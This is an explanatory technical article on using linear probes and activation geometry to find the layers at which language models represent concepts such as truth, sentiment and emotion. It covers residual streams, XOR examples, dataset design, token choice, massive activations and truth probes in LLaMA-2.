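# Locating the layers at which a language model represents a concept: linear probes and activation geometry

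## What it means to find a concept at a layer

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It works in a fixed sequence of stages, called layers, and at every layer it holds the text as lists of numbers. Researchers often ask at which layer a concept such as past tense, truth or positive sentiment appears in those numbers. To find out, they usually train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the concept from the numbers at one layer. If the probe does well on new text, the layer in some sense represents the concept. But researchers use "represents" in several senses, and which layer they identify in a given model can depend on the sense they use.

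### Tokens, blocks and the residual stream

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the embedding layer looks up a vector for each one. A stack of transformer blocks then updates these vectors. Each block has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information from earlier token positions to later ones. The MLP is a small network that processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

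Both parts add their output to the vector and leave the old content in place. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this out for layer $\ell$, leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Applying the rule again and again from the embedding $h_0$ gives a running sum:

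$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right)$$

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this view of the transformer. An activation is the vector the model computes for one token position at one layer. Because the stream is a sum, whatever block 4 writes into it is still there at block 20 unless a block in between cancels it. So a researcher who finds a concept at layer 20 has no reason yet to think that block 20 helped produce it.

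Barez and colleagues define a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information" that someone can identify across contexts, and they allow for concepts that no human word describes. Locating a concept requires a narrower definition. The researcher labels a set of texts, say 1 for past tense and 0 for present, and the concept is whatever property corresponds to those labels.

### The probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed the probe as a general tool for looking into neural networks. They worked with image classifiers, not language models. At each layer $k$ they took the activations $h_k$ and fitted a separate classifier of the form

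$$f_k(h_k) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_k + b)$$

where the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ belong to the probe alone, and the softmax function turns its scores into probabilities. Fitting the probe never changes the network, and the two researchers compared probes to thermometers placed at many points of one object.

On ResNet-50, a deep network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, a probe on the raw image was wrong 99% of the time. The error was 94% after the first of the network's sixteen residual blocks and 31% after the last, rarely rising in between. In the same paper, the random layers of a small, untrained network for handwritten digits cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Such curves therefore need careful interpretation, because a deeper layer can give a better probe score without the network having learned anything.

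### The linear representation hypothesis

A linear probe can only find what has a linear layout. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that concepts do have one: each corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the further an activation lies along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, give a typical example, in which the step from the vector for "easy" to the vector for "easiest" runs parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". As a formula, the hypothesis treats the activation for an input $x$ as a weighted sum of concept directions $\phi_i$:

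$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\phi_i$$

The weight $\alpha_i(x)$ is the strength of concept $i$ in input $x$, and the projection $\phi_i^\top h(x)$ approximates it. For a two-class concept, this leads to a rule that classifies the concept as present when $w^\top h(x) + b > 0$ and absent otherwise.

The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis is that a model represents every concept it uses linearly, and it looks false. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists several counterexamples, including the days of the week, which lie on a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. The weak version is only that some concepts have linear representations, so no counterexample could refute it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also treats the hypothesis as a family of claims.

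Lee and colleagues want every such claim to name a model, a location in it, a feature and a dataset. A feature with labels $y(x)$ then has a linear representation at layer $l$ if some $W$ and $b$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,\mathrm{loss}\left(W h_l(x) + b,\; y(x)\right)\right] \le \varepsilon$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of texts and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, its average is simply the error rate, and the claim becomes that some linear rule errs on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the texts. A concept is linearly accessible at a layer when a linear rule predicts it from that layer's activations on text that played no part in fitting the rule.

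### Why depth adds accessibility and not information

It is natural to picture a concept as missing from the early layers and present in the later ones. For the sequence as a whole, that picture is wrong. The model computes all the activations at layer 10 from those at layer 9, and so on back to the embeddings, so a later layer cannot contain anything about the input that the embeddings lacked. Alain and Bengio state this through the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If $Z$ depends on $X$ only by way of $Y$, then

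$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. They illustrate the point with a photograph of a lion next to the raw bytes of its image file. The bytes contain at least as much information, but only the photograph helps a person who has to run.

Information need not shrink with depth either. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) studies BERT, an earlier language model that reads a sentence in both directions, and assumes only that no two words in context ever receive exactly the same vector. One could then in principle reconstruct the sentence from BERT's vectors, so the vectors carry exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that decoder-only models, which read from left to right,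 also give different inputs different vectors. The mutual information between the vectors and any concept would then be the same at every layer, so plotting it against depth could not show where the model represents the concept.

What changes with depth is how easily a given kind of reader can get the information out. *Conditional probing* (2021) makes the point with an extreme case: give every sentence its own integer, and the integer has the same mutual information with any property of the sentence as BERT's vectors have, yet it is far less useful. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned the distinction into a quantity:

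$$\text{usable information} = L_{\text{without}} - L_{\text{with}}$$

To compute it, we first choose a family of predictors, such as all linear classifiers. $L_{\text{with}}$ is the average loss of the best predictor in the family when it has access to the representation, and $L_{\text{without}}$ is the loss of the best predictor that must guess the label without the representation. Computation can increase this quantity but not mutual information.

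Pimentel and colleagues trained powerful probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages from BERT and from fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. In Turkish, the probe on BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the tag, while the probe on fastText left 0.23. Perfect probes would leave no more uncertainty with BERT than with fastText, because BERT's vector determines the word and the word determines the fastText vector. They attributed the gap to the difficulty of learning this mapping from a finite dataset and concluded that future work should focus on ease of extraction.

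They also argued that anyone who wants to estimate mutual information should use the best probe available, however complex. That is right for their purpose but doesn't help locate a concept, since a perfect probe would score the same at every layer. Restricting the probe makes its scores differ between layers. Another reason to restrict it to linear rules is that attention and the MLP both begin by multiplying the stream by a matrix, so the next block can pick up a concept in a single step if the concept lies along a direction.

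Later layers cannot add information about the input to the activations of the whole sequence, but they can add it at a single position. In the sentence "greed can blind love", the embedding-layer vector for "love" encodes the word and perhaps its position, but nothing about "greed" or "blind". A probe at that position cannot detect that "love" is the object of the verb until attention has brought in information from the earlier words. If probe accuracy rises with depth, the model may have made the information easier to read or moved it to the position being probed.

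### A concept that no line can read

The exclusive or (XOR) is the simplest case in which all the information is present and a linear probe still fails. The XOR of two yes-or-no features is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The truth of a simple sentence is the XOR of $a$ and $b$, where $a$ is 1 if the sentence contains "not" and $b$ is 1 if the claim without the "not" is true.

| Sentence | $a$ | $b$ | Sentence is true | $ab$ |
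|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Paris is in Spain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paris is not in Spain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a layer holds $a$ along one direction and $b$ along another, and nothing else relevant. A linear probe for truth would need weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and a constant $c$ such that $w_1 a + w_2 b + c$ is positive for the two true sentences and negative for the two false ones. Adding the conditions for the true sentences gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2c > 0$. Adding those for the false sentences gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2c < 0$. No numbers satisfy both, so a linear probe can classify at most three of the four sentences correctly.

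Now let the MLP of the next block compute the product $ab$. One unit is enough, since $\max(0, a + b - 1)$ equals 1 when both features are 1 and equals 0 otherwise. The block writes the product into the residual stream along a new direction, and truth becomes a linear function of what the stream contains:

$$a \oplus b = a + b - 2ab$$

Linear accuracy jumps from 75% to 100% between two neighbouring layers. A nonlinear probe would have scored 100% at both.

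Lee and colleagues recount the case of a small GPT model trained on move records of the board game Othello. Linear probes that tried to tell black discs from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the labels instead distinguished the discs of the player about to move from those of the opponent, accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth of seven layers. The two labellings differ by one XOR, because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Anyone who had tried only the colour labels might have concluded that the model did not represent the board linearly.

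*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* discusses why language models seem to represent many XORs linearly even when they have no obvious use for them. One explanation it considers is that these representations are an accidental side effect of other useful computation. If so, a probe can succeed on a combination of features that the model never needed.

### Four questions in one

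In a hypothetical model with 30 blocks, the MLP in block 9 computes whether a statement is true, at the position of the statement's last word. Attention in block 12 copies the result to the full stop, where a researcher has placed the probes. Probe accuracy there first exceeds 90% at layer 12 and peaks at layer 17. Block 22 then uses the result to choose between the answers "true" and "false". Someone could defend layer 9, 12, 17 or 22 as the place where the model represents truth.

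Layer 12 is the first layer at which the concept is linearly accessible at that position. This onset layer depends on the threshold, so the researcher has to choose the threshold in advance.

Layer 17 is the peak layer, where the concept is most accessible. In language models the peak often falls near the middle. Lee and colleagues cite studies that found this pattern for sentiment, political perspective and several other concepts. In one of these studies, on a 28-layer model, probing and steering worked best at layer 15, a relative depth of 0.54 (the layer's index divided by that of the last block). In ResNet-50, by contrast, probes improved steadily with depth. The difference may arise because Alain and Bengio probed for the same classes that their networks' last layer had to separate, whereas a language model's last layer has to predict a token. There is no settled explanation for the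 strength of the middle layers, which Lee and colleagues list as an open problem. The mathematical arguments for linear structure mostly concern the final layer, just before the model picks a token.

The model computes the concept in block 9, but probes at the full stop don't reveal this. Probes at other positions would help, but a probe reads the running sum, so it can't identify what each component contributed. In the Othello and XOR cases, the information needed to compute a concept may also be present well before any linear probe can read the concept.

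The model uses the concept at block 22. Lee and colleagues distinguish between forming a representation and using it to produce the output, and probes can show only the first. To show use, researchers have to change the activations and watch what the model does. Some definitions include such a test. For a two-valued attribute, *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) includes the condition that adding the concept's direction to the model's final vector makes the attribute more probable.

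A study that aims to answer these questions goes through roughly these steps:

1. Choose the texts, the token position and the activations to record.
2. Train a linear probe at every layer.
3. Measure how far apart the classes lie at every layer, and in which direction.
4. Read the intermediate layers through the model's own output vocabulary.
5. Check whether the probe could have learned the task by itself.
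6. Check whether it reads word identity in place of the concept.
7. Choose a layer, even where the curve is flat or the methods disagree.
8. Intervene on the activations at that layer and see whether the output changes.

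## Which text, token and activations to measure

Two papers looked for emotion in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B and reported different depths. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) found emotions easiest to detect in early layers. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy climbed until the middle layers, levelling off at layer 10 of 16 in the smaller model. The first paper used short texts with six emotion labels, while the second used descriptions of situations with 13 labels and ended each with a prompt that made the emotion the next word. Any of these differences could change the layer at which emotion is easiest to detect.

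### Building the texts

Researchers usually start from contrast pairs, which are two texts that differ only in the concept. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, filled one template with either two positive words ("incredible", "enjoyed") or two negative ones ("horrible", "hated"). The rest of the text is constant, so any difference between the activations must come from the concept or from the words that express it. The two texts should also have the same number of tokens, since otherwise the last token's position differs between the classes and a probe can use it to tell them apart. For real film reviews, Tigges and colleagues paired phrases with equal numbers of tokens.

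The labels need to be balanced. If 80% of the texts are in the past tense, a rule that always answers "past" scores 80% at every layer, and a researcher who had set the onset threshold at 75% would place the onset at the embedding. The words need balancing too. In a dataset about truth, each city and each country should occur equally often in true and false statements:

| | is in the United States | is in Canada |
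|---|---|---|
| The city of Chicago | true | false |
| The city of Toronto | false | true |

Neither name alone now helps predict the label. Truth is the XOR of the two names, so no linear rule based only on which names occur can classify all four sentences correctly.

The researcher then divides the texts into a training set and a test set, and both members of a pair must go in the same set. Suppose the training set contains "The city of Chicago is in Canada", labelled "false", and the test set contains the true sentence about Chicago. A probe with enough free weights can learn to output "false" whenever the text mentions Chicago, and then get the test sentence wrong. Splitting pairs can therefore push accuracy below 50%. Splitting near-copies that share a label has the opposite effect, because the probe can score well by matching the copy without having learned the concept.

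Both errors should be worst in the layers where word identity is easiest to read. Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models in *Model Internal Sleuthing* and found that these are the early layers, so a bad split can distort the shape of the curve over depth as well as its height. The remedy is to give each pair or template a group number and assign whole groups to one side of the split.

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, probed for relations between two words, such as "happy" and "sad". No dictionary word occurred in both the training and test sets, but the same three sentence templates did. When they tested Llama 3.1 8B on a new template, accuracy averaged over all layers fell by 25 percentage points, and on the bare word pair it fell by 17. They report that accuracy at the best layer remained largely stable. The flat accuracy curve across layers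 on familiar wording was therefore partly due to the templates.

### Choosing the token

Most current language models use causal attention, in which each position can draw only on itself and the positions before it. The activation at position $t$ and layer $\ell$ is thus a function of the first $t$ tokens alone:

$$h_\ell^{(t)} = F_\ell(x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

The sentences "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and "The city of Chicago is in Illinois" share their first six words, so the vectors at those positions are identical at every layer. A truth probe placed there must give both sentences the same answer, so it gets exactly one of them right. At "in", the model may already favour the correct place as the next token, but it does so equally in both sentences. The vectors can represent the first sentence as false only from "Canada" onwards.

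Even at "Canada", a probe on a balanced dataset performs at chance on the embedding and can improve only after attention has brought in information about Chicago. The same rule applies to words that the model splits into several tokens. Li and Subramani use the activations at the last token of such a word, because those at the first token cannot reflect the rest of the word.

If a researcher probes the word that expresses the concept, the onset can come very early. Tigges and colleagues fitted sentiment directions in the first layer of GPT-2 small and examined the words in ordinary web text that lay furthest out along them. GPT-4 judged that 78–89% of these words had the expected sentiment, depending on how the direction was fitted. But this is the sentiment of the word, which can differ from that of the phrase. In "You never fail", the sentiment measured at "fail" starts negative and turns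 positive a few layers later. Across 27 such negations, the sentiment measured along one fitted direction changed sign between layers 1 and 10 in every case, and along another in 78% of cases. A researcher will therefore find an earlier onset by labelling words than by labelling what the phrases mean.

Models also collect information about a phrase or sentence at later tokens that have no such meaning of their own. Tigges and colleagues call this the summarization motif. They gave Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them, and the model had to predict whether one of the two would feel excited or nervous about a gala. They then used activation patching, which replaces some activations with those from a run on a different text. Here they took the replacements from a version with the preferences reversed, and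 measured how far the gap between the scores for "excited" and "nervous" fell:

| What they replaced | Change in the gap |
|---|---|
| The whole phrase, with its comma | −75% |
| The words before the comma only | −38% |
| The commas only | −37% |

The commas mattered about as much as the words that stated the preference. In a further test, the researchers ended each preference with a full stop and varied how much irrelevant text followed it. Patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases when no text was inserted, and 1.15 times the effect when 22 tokens were inserted.

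These stories were artificial, but the same researchers also found the pattern in film reviews. They chose reviews containing a comma that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the sentiment direction at every token lowered accuracy to 62%. Removing it only at the commas lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, nearly half as much, even though the researchers had not specifically chosen reviews whose commas follow a sentiment phrase. Punctuation is therefore a sensible place to probe for sentiment. It is less certain that models store other sentence-level concepts there, and Tigges and colleagues wanted the pattern studied in more contexts.

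The final token of the prompt is another common choice, because the model predicts its next word from that position. In Llama 3.2 1B, Tak and colleagues found that the emotion signal grew steadily over the last five tokens. However, they kept only the texts for which the model named the labelled emotion. The model's output matrix therefore already picks the right emotion for every text, which guarantees that a linear rule exists at the last layer. Probe accuracy there partly reflects the answer the model is about to give. They also found that the final token first attends to the emotional words at layer 9, just before accuracy levels off. Layer 10 may therefore be where the information reaches the final token, and the emotional words themselves may have carried it earlier.

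A third option is to combine, or pool, the activations of all the tokens. Di Palma and colleagues compared the last token with five ways of pooling, including the mean and the maximum of each coordinate over the text, and found that the last token was not consistently the most informative. In their example, "happy" is near the end of "My name is XYZ and I'm happy" but not of "I'm happy because my name is XYZ".

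The mean is less useful for finding the layer at which a concept arises. If a concept shifts the activation by $\delta$ at one of $T$ positions, it shifts the mean by only $\delta/T$. Unrelated variation shrinks too, but only by a factor of $\sqrt{T}$ if it is independent across positions, so averaging over a long text can hide a concept that is clear at one position. The mean can also make a concept detectable before any block has run. At the embedding it is an average of word vectors, and a probe can often detect a positive review from words like "wonderful". Word-based baselines measure how well such words alone predict the label. Pooling can show that a layer represents the concept somewhere in the text, but to see how the concept emerges across layers, a researcher needs separate curves for the concept word, the punctuation and the final token.

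### Choosing the stream and numbering the layers

At each block a researcher can record the attention output, the MLP output or the residual stream after both additions. The residual stream is the usual choice because the next block takes it as input and because it gives the highest scores in most comparisons. Li and Subramani trained probes to identify a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked". In the middle layers, accuracy was about 0.6–0.9 on the residual stream and 0.2–0.4 on attention outputs. For grammatical features such as tense and number, accuracy on both stayed between 0.7 and 1.0. Diera and Scherp also got their best results from the residual stream, with the MLP output slightly behind in Llama 3.1. Tak and colleagues saw no clear difference between the residual stream and the MLP output.

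The outputs of attention and the MLP are useful for finding what a particular block adds. In the earlier example of a 30-block model, block 12 copies the truth of a statement to the full stop. A residual-stream probe at the full stop may succeed at layer 12 and at every layer after it. A probe on attention outputs could succeed at block 12 and fail again at block 13, which would suggest that block 12 does the copying. This is only a hint, because a block can also output a concept that its input already contained.

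Layer numbers cause a simpler problem. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, count the embedding as layer 0, while Diera and Scherp give that number to the first block. Both studies include GPT-2 with its 12 blocks, so the same activation has two numbers:

| Activation in GPT-2 | Embedding is layer 0 | First block is layer 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0 | none |
| Output of the first block | 1 | 0 |
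| Output of the sixth block | 6 | 5 |
| Output of the last block | 12 | 11 |

Di Palma and colleagues use another convention, writing the output of layer $l$ as $x^{(l+1)}$. Converting to relative depth does not fully remove the discrepancy, because the sixth block lies at 6/12 = 0.50 in one numbering system and 5/11 = 0.45 in the other. An error of one layer also matters when a researcher later adds a direction to the activations, since it may go in a block too early or too late. A description such as "the output of the sixth block" avoids the ambiguity.

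### Growing norms and very large values

The residual stream is a running sum, so its vectors tend to get longer with depth. If every block added a vector of length $s$ at right angles to the existing stream, the norm, or length, of the activation would follow

$$\|h_\ell\|^2 = \|h_0\|^2 + \ell s^2$$

The residual stream vector grows faster when additions point in its direction and more slowly when they cancel old content. This growth has little effect on the model's computation, because layer normalisation rescales the vector before each block uses it, but it can distort a researcher's measurements. If all activations at one layer were ten times as long as at another, the distance between the two class averages would also be ten times as large, yet a linear rule could separate the classes equally well at both layers.

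The same problem affects probes that penalise large weights. Li and Subramani used such a probe, called ridge regression, with the solution

$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

where the rows of $X$ are activations, $Y$ holds the labels and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Multiplying $X$ by $c$ gives the same predictions as leaving $X$ alone and dividing $\lambda$ by $c^2$. With activations ten times as long, the same $\lambda$ is in effect only a hundredth as strong, so a fixed penalty restrains early layers more than late ones.

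A few dimensions can also be far larger than the rest. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors. Timkey and van Schijndel found that one to five of the 768 dimensions dominated it in BERT, GPT-2 and two other models of that generation. In the last layer of XLNet, one dimension averaged 180, while the others averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. The dominant dimensions often responded to full stops or to the first position in the text.

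Dimensions with unusually large spread could also create false differences between layers. Earlier work had found that similarity between word vectors matched human judgements poorly in the final layers, as if the models had lost word meaning there. When Timkey and van Schijndel rescaled every dimension to the same spread, similarity in the late layers matched human judgements about as well as in the middle ones.

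*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a more extreme case in larger models. At a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was about 2,600, while the median magnitude was 0.2. At most four of about 40,000 values were this extreme. These extreme values lay in two fixed dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appeared abruptly at layer 2 and stayed nearly constant until layer 30. Other models, including Mistral-7B, also had them at commas and at words like "and". The activations at a full stop may therefore contain both useful sentence-level information and a few enormous values unrelated to it.

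The model's performance depends on these values. When Sun and colleagues set the four to zero at layer 2, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their averages instead made almost no difference, which suggests that they act as constants. Timkey and van Schijndel, by contrast, zeroed the dominant dimensions in the last layer of GPT-2 with little effect on its predictions. The two studies used different models and changed activations at different depths, which matters because a change at layer 2 passes through nearly all of the model's blocks.

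The size of the largest activations varies widely among newer models. Li and Subramani measured values of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30–40 in Llama-3-8B. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still describes massive activations as pervasive, and traces their onset to a single coordinate in the input of one block's MLP. A researcher should check the largest value at every layer of the model being studied.

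Pooling can turn such a constant into a misleading signal. In LLaMA2-13B, the largest value averages −1,277.5 with a standard deviation of 14.6, and it occurs only at the first token. It contributes about −63.9 to the mean over a 20-token text and −60.8 over a 21-token text. This difference of about 3 is several times the variation between texts of the same length. If the texts in one class contain an extra "not", a probe can therefore detect the class from text length alone. Leaving the first token out of the mean removes this signal in LLaMA2-13B, but may not be enough in models that also have large values at punctuation.

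### When to standardise

Standardising means subtracting the mean $\mu_j$ of each dimension $j$ and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma_j$:

$$z_j = \frac{x_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

The researcher standardizes the recorded copy of the activations and leaves the model unchanged. Each layer needs its own $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$, which should be computed from the training texts only, so that no information about the test texts enters the probe. Diera and Scherp followed this rule and also set a minimum for $\sigma_j$, because dividing by a value near zero would magnify noise in a dimension that hardly varies.

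Standardising does not change which classes a linear probe can separate, because any linear rule on $z$ is also a linear rule on $x$, with weights $w_j/\sigma_j$ and a different constant. A probe trained to convergence without a penalty should therefore give the same predictions either way. For penalised probes, standardising is a sensible default when comparing layers, since it puts them all on the same scale. Standardising directly affects distances and cosine similarities, so both versions are worth reporting.

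Raw units are better for adding a direction back into the model. A difference of means in standardised units has to be multiplied by $\sigma_j$ in each dimension first, or the intervention will push the activations in a different direction from the one that separates the classes.

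## Training a linear probe at every layer

Probing takes little computation once a researcher has recorded the activations. For a model with 32 layers, the researcher trains 32 linear classifiers, one per layer, and plots how accurately each predicts the concept on new text. Which layer the researcher identifies depends on how they train the probes and how they reduce the curve to a single number.

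### Logistic regression

The usual probe is logistic regression. At layer $\ell$ it turns a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates into a probability that text $x_i$ contains the concept:

$$p_i = \sigma\left(w_\ell^\top h_\ell(x_i) + b_\ell\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training looks for the weights $w_\ell$ and constant $b_\ell$ that minimise

$$J(w_\ell, b_\ell) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big] + \frac{\lambda}{2n}\|w_\ell\|^2$$

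The sum is large when the probe gives the correct labels a low probability, and the last term penalises large weights. Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) used an objective of this form on nine models in *Exploring Concept Depth*.

The penalty matters because activations have so many dimensions. A linear rule with $d$ weights and a constant can fit any labelling of almost any $d+1$ points. Activations in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 dimensions, so a probe trained on 1,000 texts can usually fit even random labels perfectly. Its accuracy on the training texts is therefore not evidence that the activations represent the concept. When some set of weights separates the classes perfectly, training without a penalty also has no best solution, because scaling up those weights always lowers the loss further.

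The procedure is:

1. Divide the texts once into training, validation and test sets, and use the same division at every layer.
2. At each layer, standardise the activations with means and standard deviations from the training set.
3. Fit the probe with several values of $\lambda$ and keep the one with the lowest loss on the validation set.
4. Measure the probe's performance on the test set.
5. Repeat with other random divisions and plot the average and the spread for every layer.

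If the texts were split into training and test sets separately for each layer, layer 12 could look better than layer 11 only because its test texts were easier. When texts are scarce, cross-validation makes fuller use of them. Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, split 1,128 questions into six parts and tested probes on each part after training them on the other five.

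Most studies report accuracy. An alternative is AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random text with the concept above a random text without it. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Unlike accuracy, it does not depend on the constant $b_\ell$. If a new kind of text raises all the scores by the same amount, accuracy falls but AUROC stays the same. A high AUROC with low accuracy on new texts suggests that the direction still separates texts with the concept from those without it, and only the threshold is wrong.

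### The difference of means

A simpler probe needs no optimisation. The researcher averages the activations of each class and takes the vector from one average to the other:

$$\delta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad p(h) = \sigma(\delta^\top h)$$

Here $h$ is an activation from which the researcher has subtracted the overall mean. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call this mass-mean probing. They also give a corrected form,

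$$p(h) = \sigma(\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} h)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations around their class averages. This is linear discriminant analysis, a method that Ronald Fisher published in 1936. Marks and Tegmark prove that if both classes are normally distributed with the same $\Sigma$, logistic regression on unlimited data also finds the direction $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$.

The correction can point the probe well away from the concept. Suppose activations have two coordinates, with true statements averaging $(1, 0)$ and false ones $(-1, 0)$, so that $\delta = (2, 0)$. An unrelated feature, say formality, moves the activations along the diagonal $(1, 1)$ by a normally distributed amount with variance 1. Each coordinate also has independent normal noise of variance 1. Then

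$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}\delta = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4/3 \\ -2/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

This direction lies 27 degrees from the truth axis. The negative weight on the vertical coordinate raises accuracy from 76% to 79% because that coordinate partly reflects how far formality has moved the text, and the probe can subtract the effect. But a researcher who added the corrected direction to the activations would also change the vertical coordinate, which is unrelated to truth.

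So the better classifier is not necessarily the better estimate of the concept's direction. With balanced classes, the loss at zero weights falls fastest along $\delta$, so a very strong penalty keeps the logistic probe's direction close to the difference of means. With fewer texts than dimensions, the estimated $\Sigma$ has no inverse, so a researcher using the corrected form has to stabilise the estimate, for instance by adding a small constant to its diagonal.

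### Truth in LLaMA-2

Marks and Tegmark compared these probes on the truth of simple statements, using the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of LLaMA-2. Most of their datasets follow a template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'" or "x is larger than y". Others negate these statements, replace "larger" with "smaller" or join two statements about cities with "and" or "or". The datasets range from 354 translations to 1,980 number comparisons. They also tested the probes on three more varied collections, the largest with 31,960 statements.

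"The Geometry of Truth" chose where to probe by patching activations from a prompt with a true statement about Toronto into a run on a false one about Chicago, one position and layer at a time. Patching the city name, the end of the statement or the end of the prompt changed the model's true-or-false answer. The paper then probed the full stop after the statement, at the deepest layer where patching it had a clear effect, which was layer 15 in the 13B model.

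The comparison of probes therefore uses one layer per model. In plots of the 13B model's activations across layers, drawn along the directions of greatest variance, true and false statements separated abruptly in the early-middle layers, and later when the statements had a more complicated structure. The direction of separation also changed between layers. In early layers, the direction from false to true for statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two were roughly at right angles around layer 12 and aligned in later layers.

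Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent something like close association. Paris and France are closely associated in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", but only the first is true. A probe trained only on affirmative statements could succeed by detecting this association, so it might start to succeed several layers before the model represents truth. Adding negated statements to the training set prevents the probe from succeeding this way.

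Marks and Tegmark also tested how well the probes transferred to other datasets. They trained on 80% of the statements in each training set and tested on every other dataset in full. They compared logistic regression, the difference of means and contrast-consistent search, which finds a direction from pairs of opposite statements without using labels. Probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements about cities generalised better than probes trained only on affirmative statements, mainly because they handled negated translations better. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained with every method on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly, although the two topics have almost nothing in common. The difference of means did worse than the other methods in the 7B model and about as well in the larger models.

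For transfer to other datasets, they used the plain difference of means. They applied the covariance correction only when the training and test statements came from the same dataset, because the correction removes features that vary in the training texts, and other texts may vary in other ways. A reply in the online discussion of *How well do truth probes generalise* also reports that linear discriminant analysis improved results on familiar data but generalised worse than the difference of means.

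A truth probe might detect only whether text is probable. To check this, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on 10,000 non-factual passages that ended in either the most likely or the hundredth most likely token. These probes worked on the Spanish translations, where the truth of a statement correlated at 0.95 with its log probability under the 70B model. They did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be improbable, such as the negated translations, where the correlation was −0.89. The truth probes must therefore detect more than probability.

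The methods differed much more in their effect on the model. Marks and Tegmark added each probe's direction to the activations of false Spanish translations, or subtracted it for true ones, and asked the model for a verdict of "TRUE" or "FALSE". They measured the gap between the probabilities of these two answers. For false statements, the normalised effect is

$$\frac{\text{gap after adding the direction} - \text{gap before}}{\text{gap for true statements} - \text{gap before}}$$

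An effect of 0 means no change, while 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it did genuine true ones. Each cell gives the effect for logistic regression, then for the difference of means:

| Training data | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.77 | 0.19 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.99 / 0.89 |
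| Cities and negations | 0.33 / 0.85 | 0.52 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 / 0.71 | 0.27 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.67 | 0.96 / 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 / 0.26 | 0.13 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.66 | 1.02 / 1.03 |
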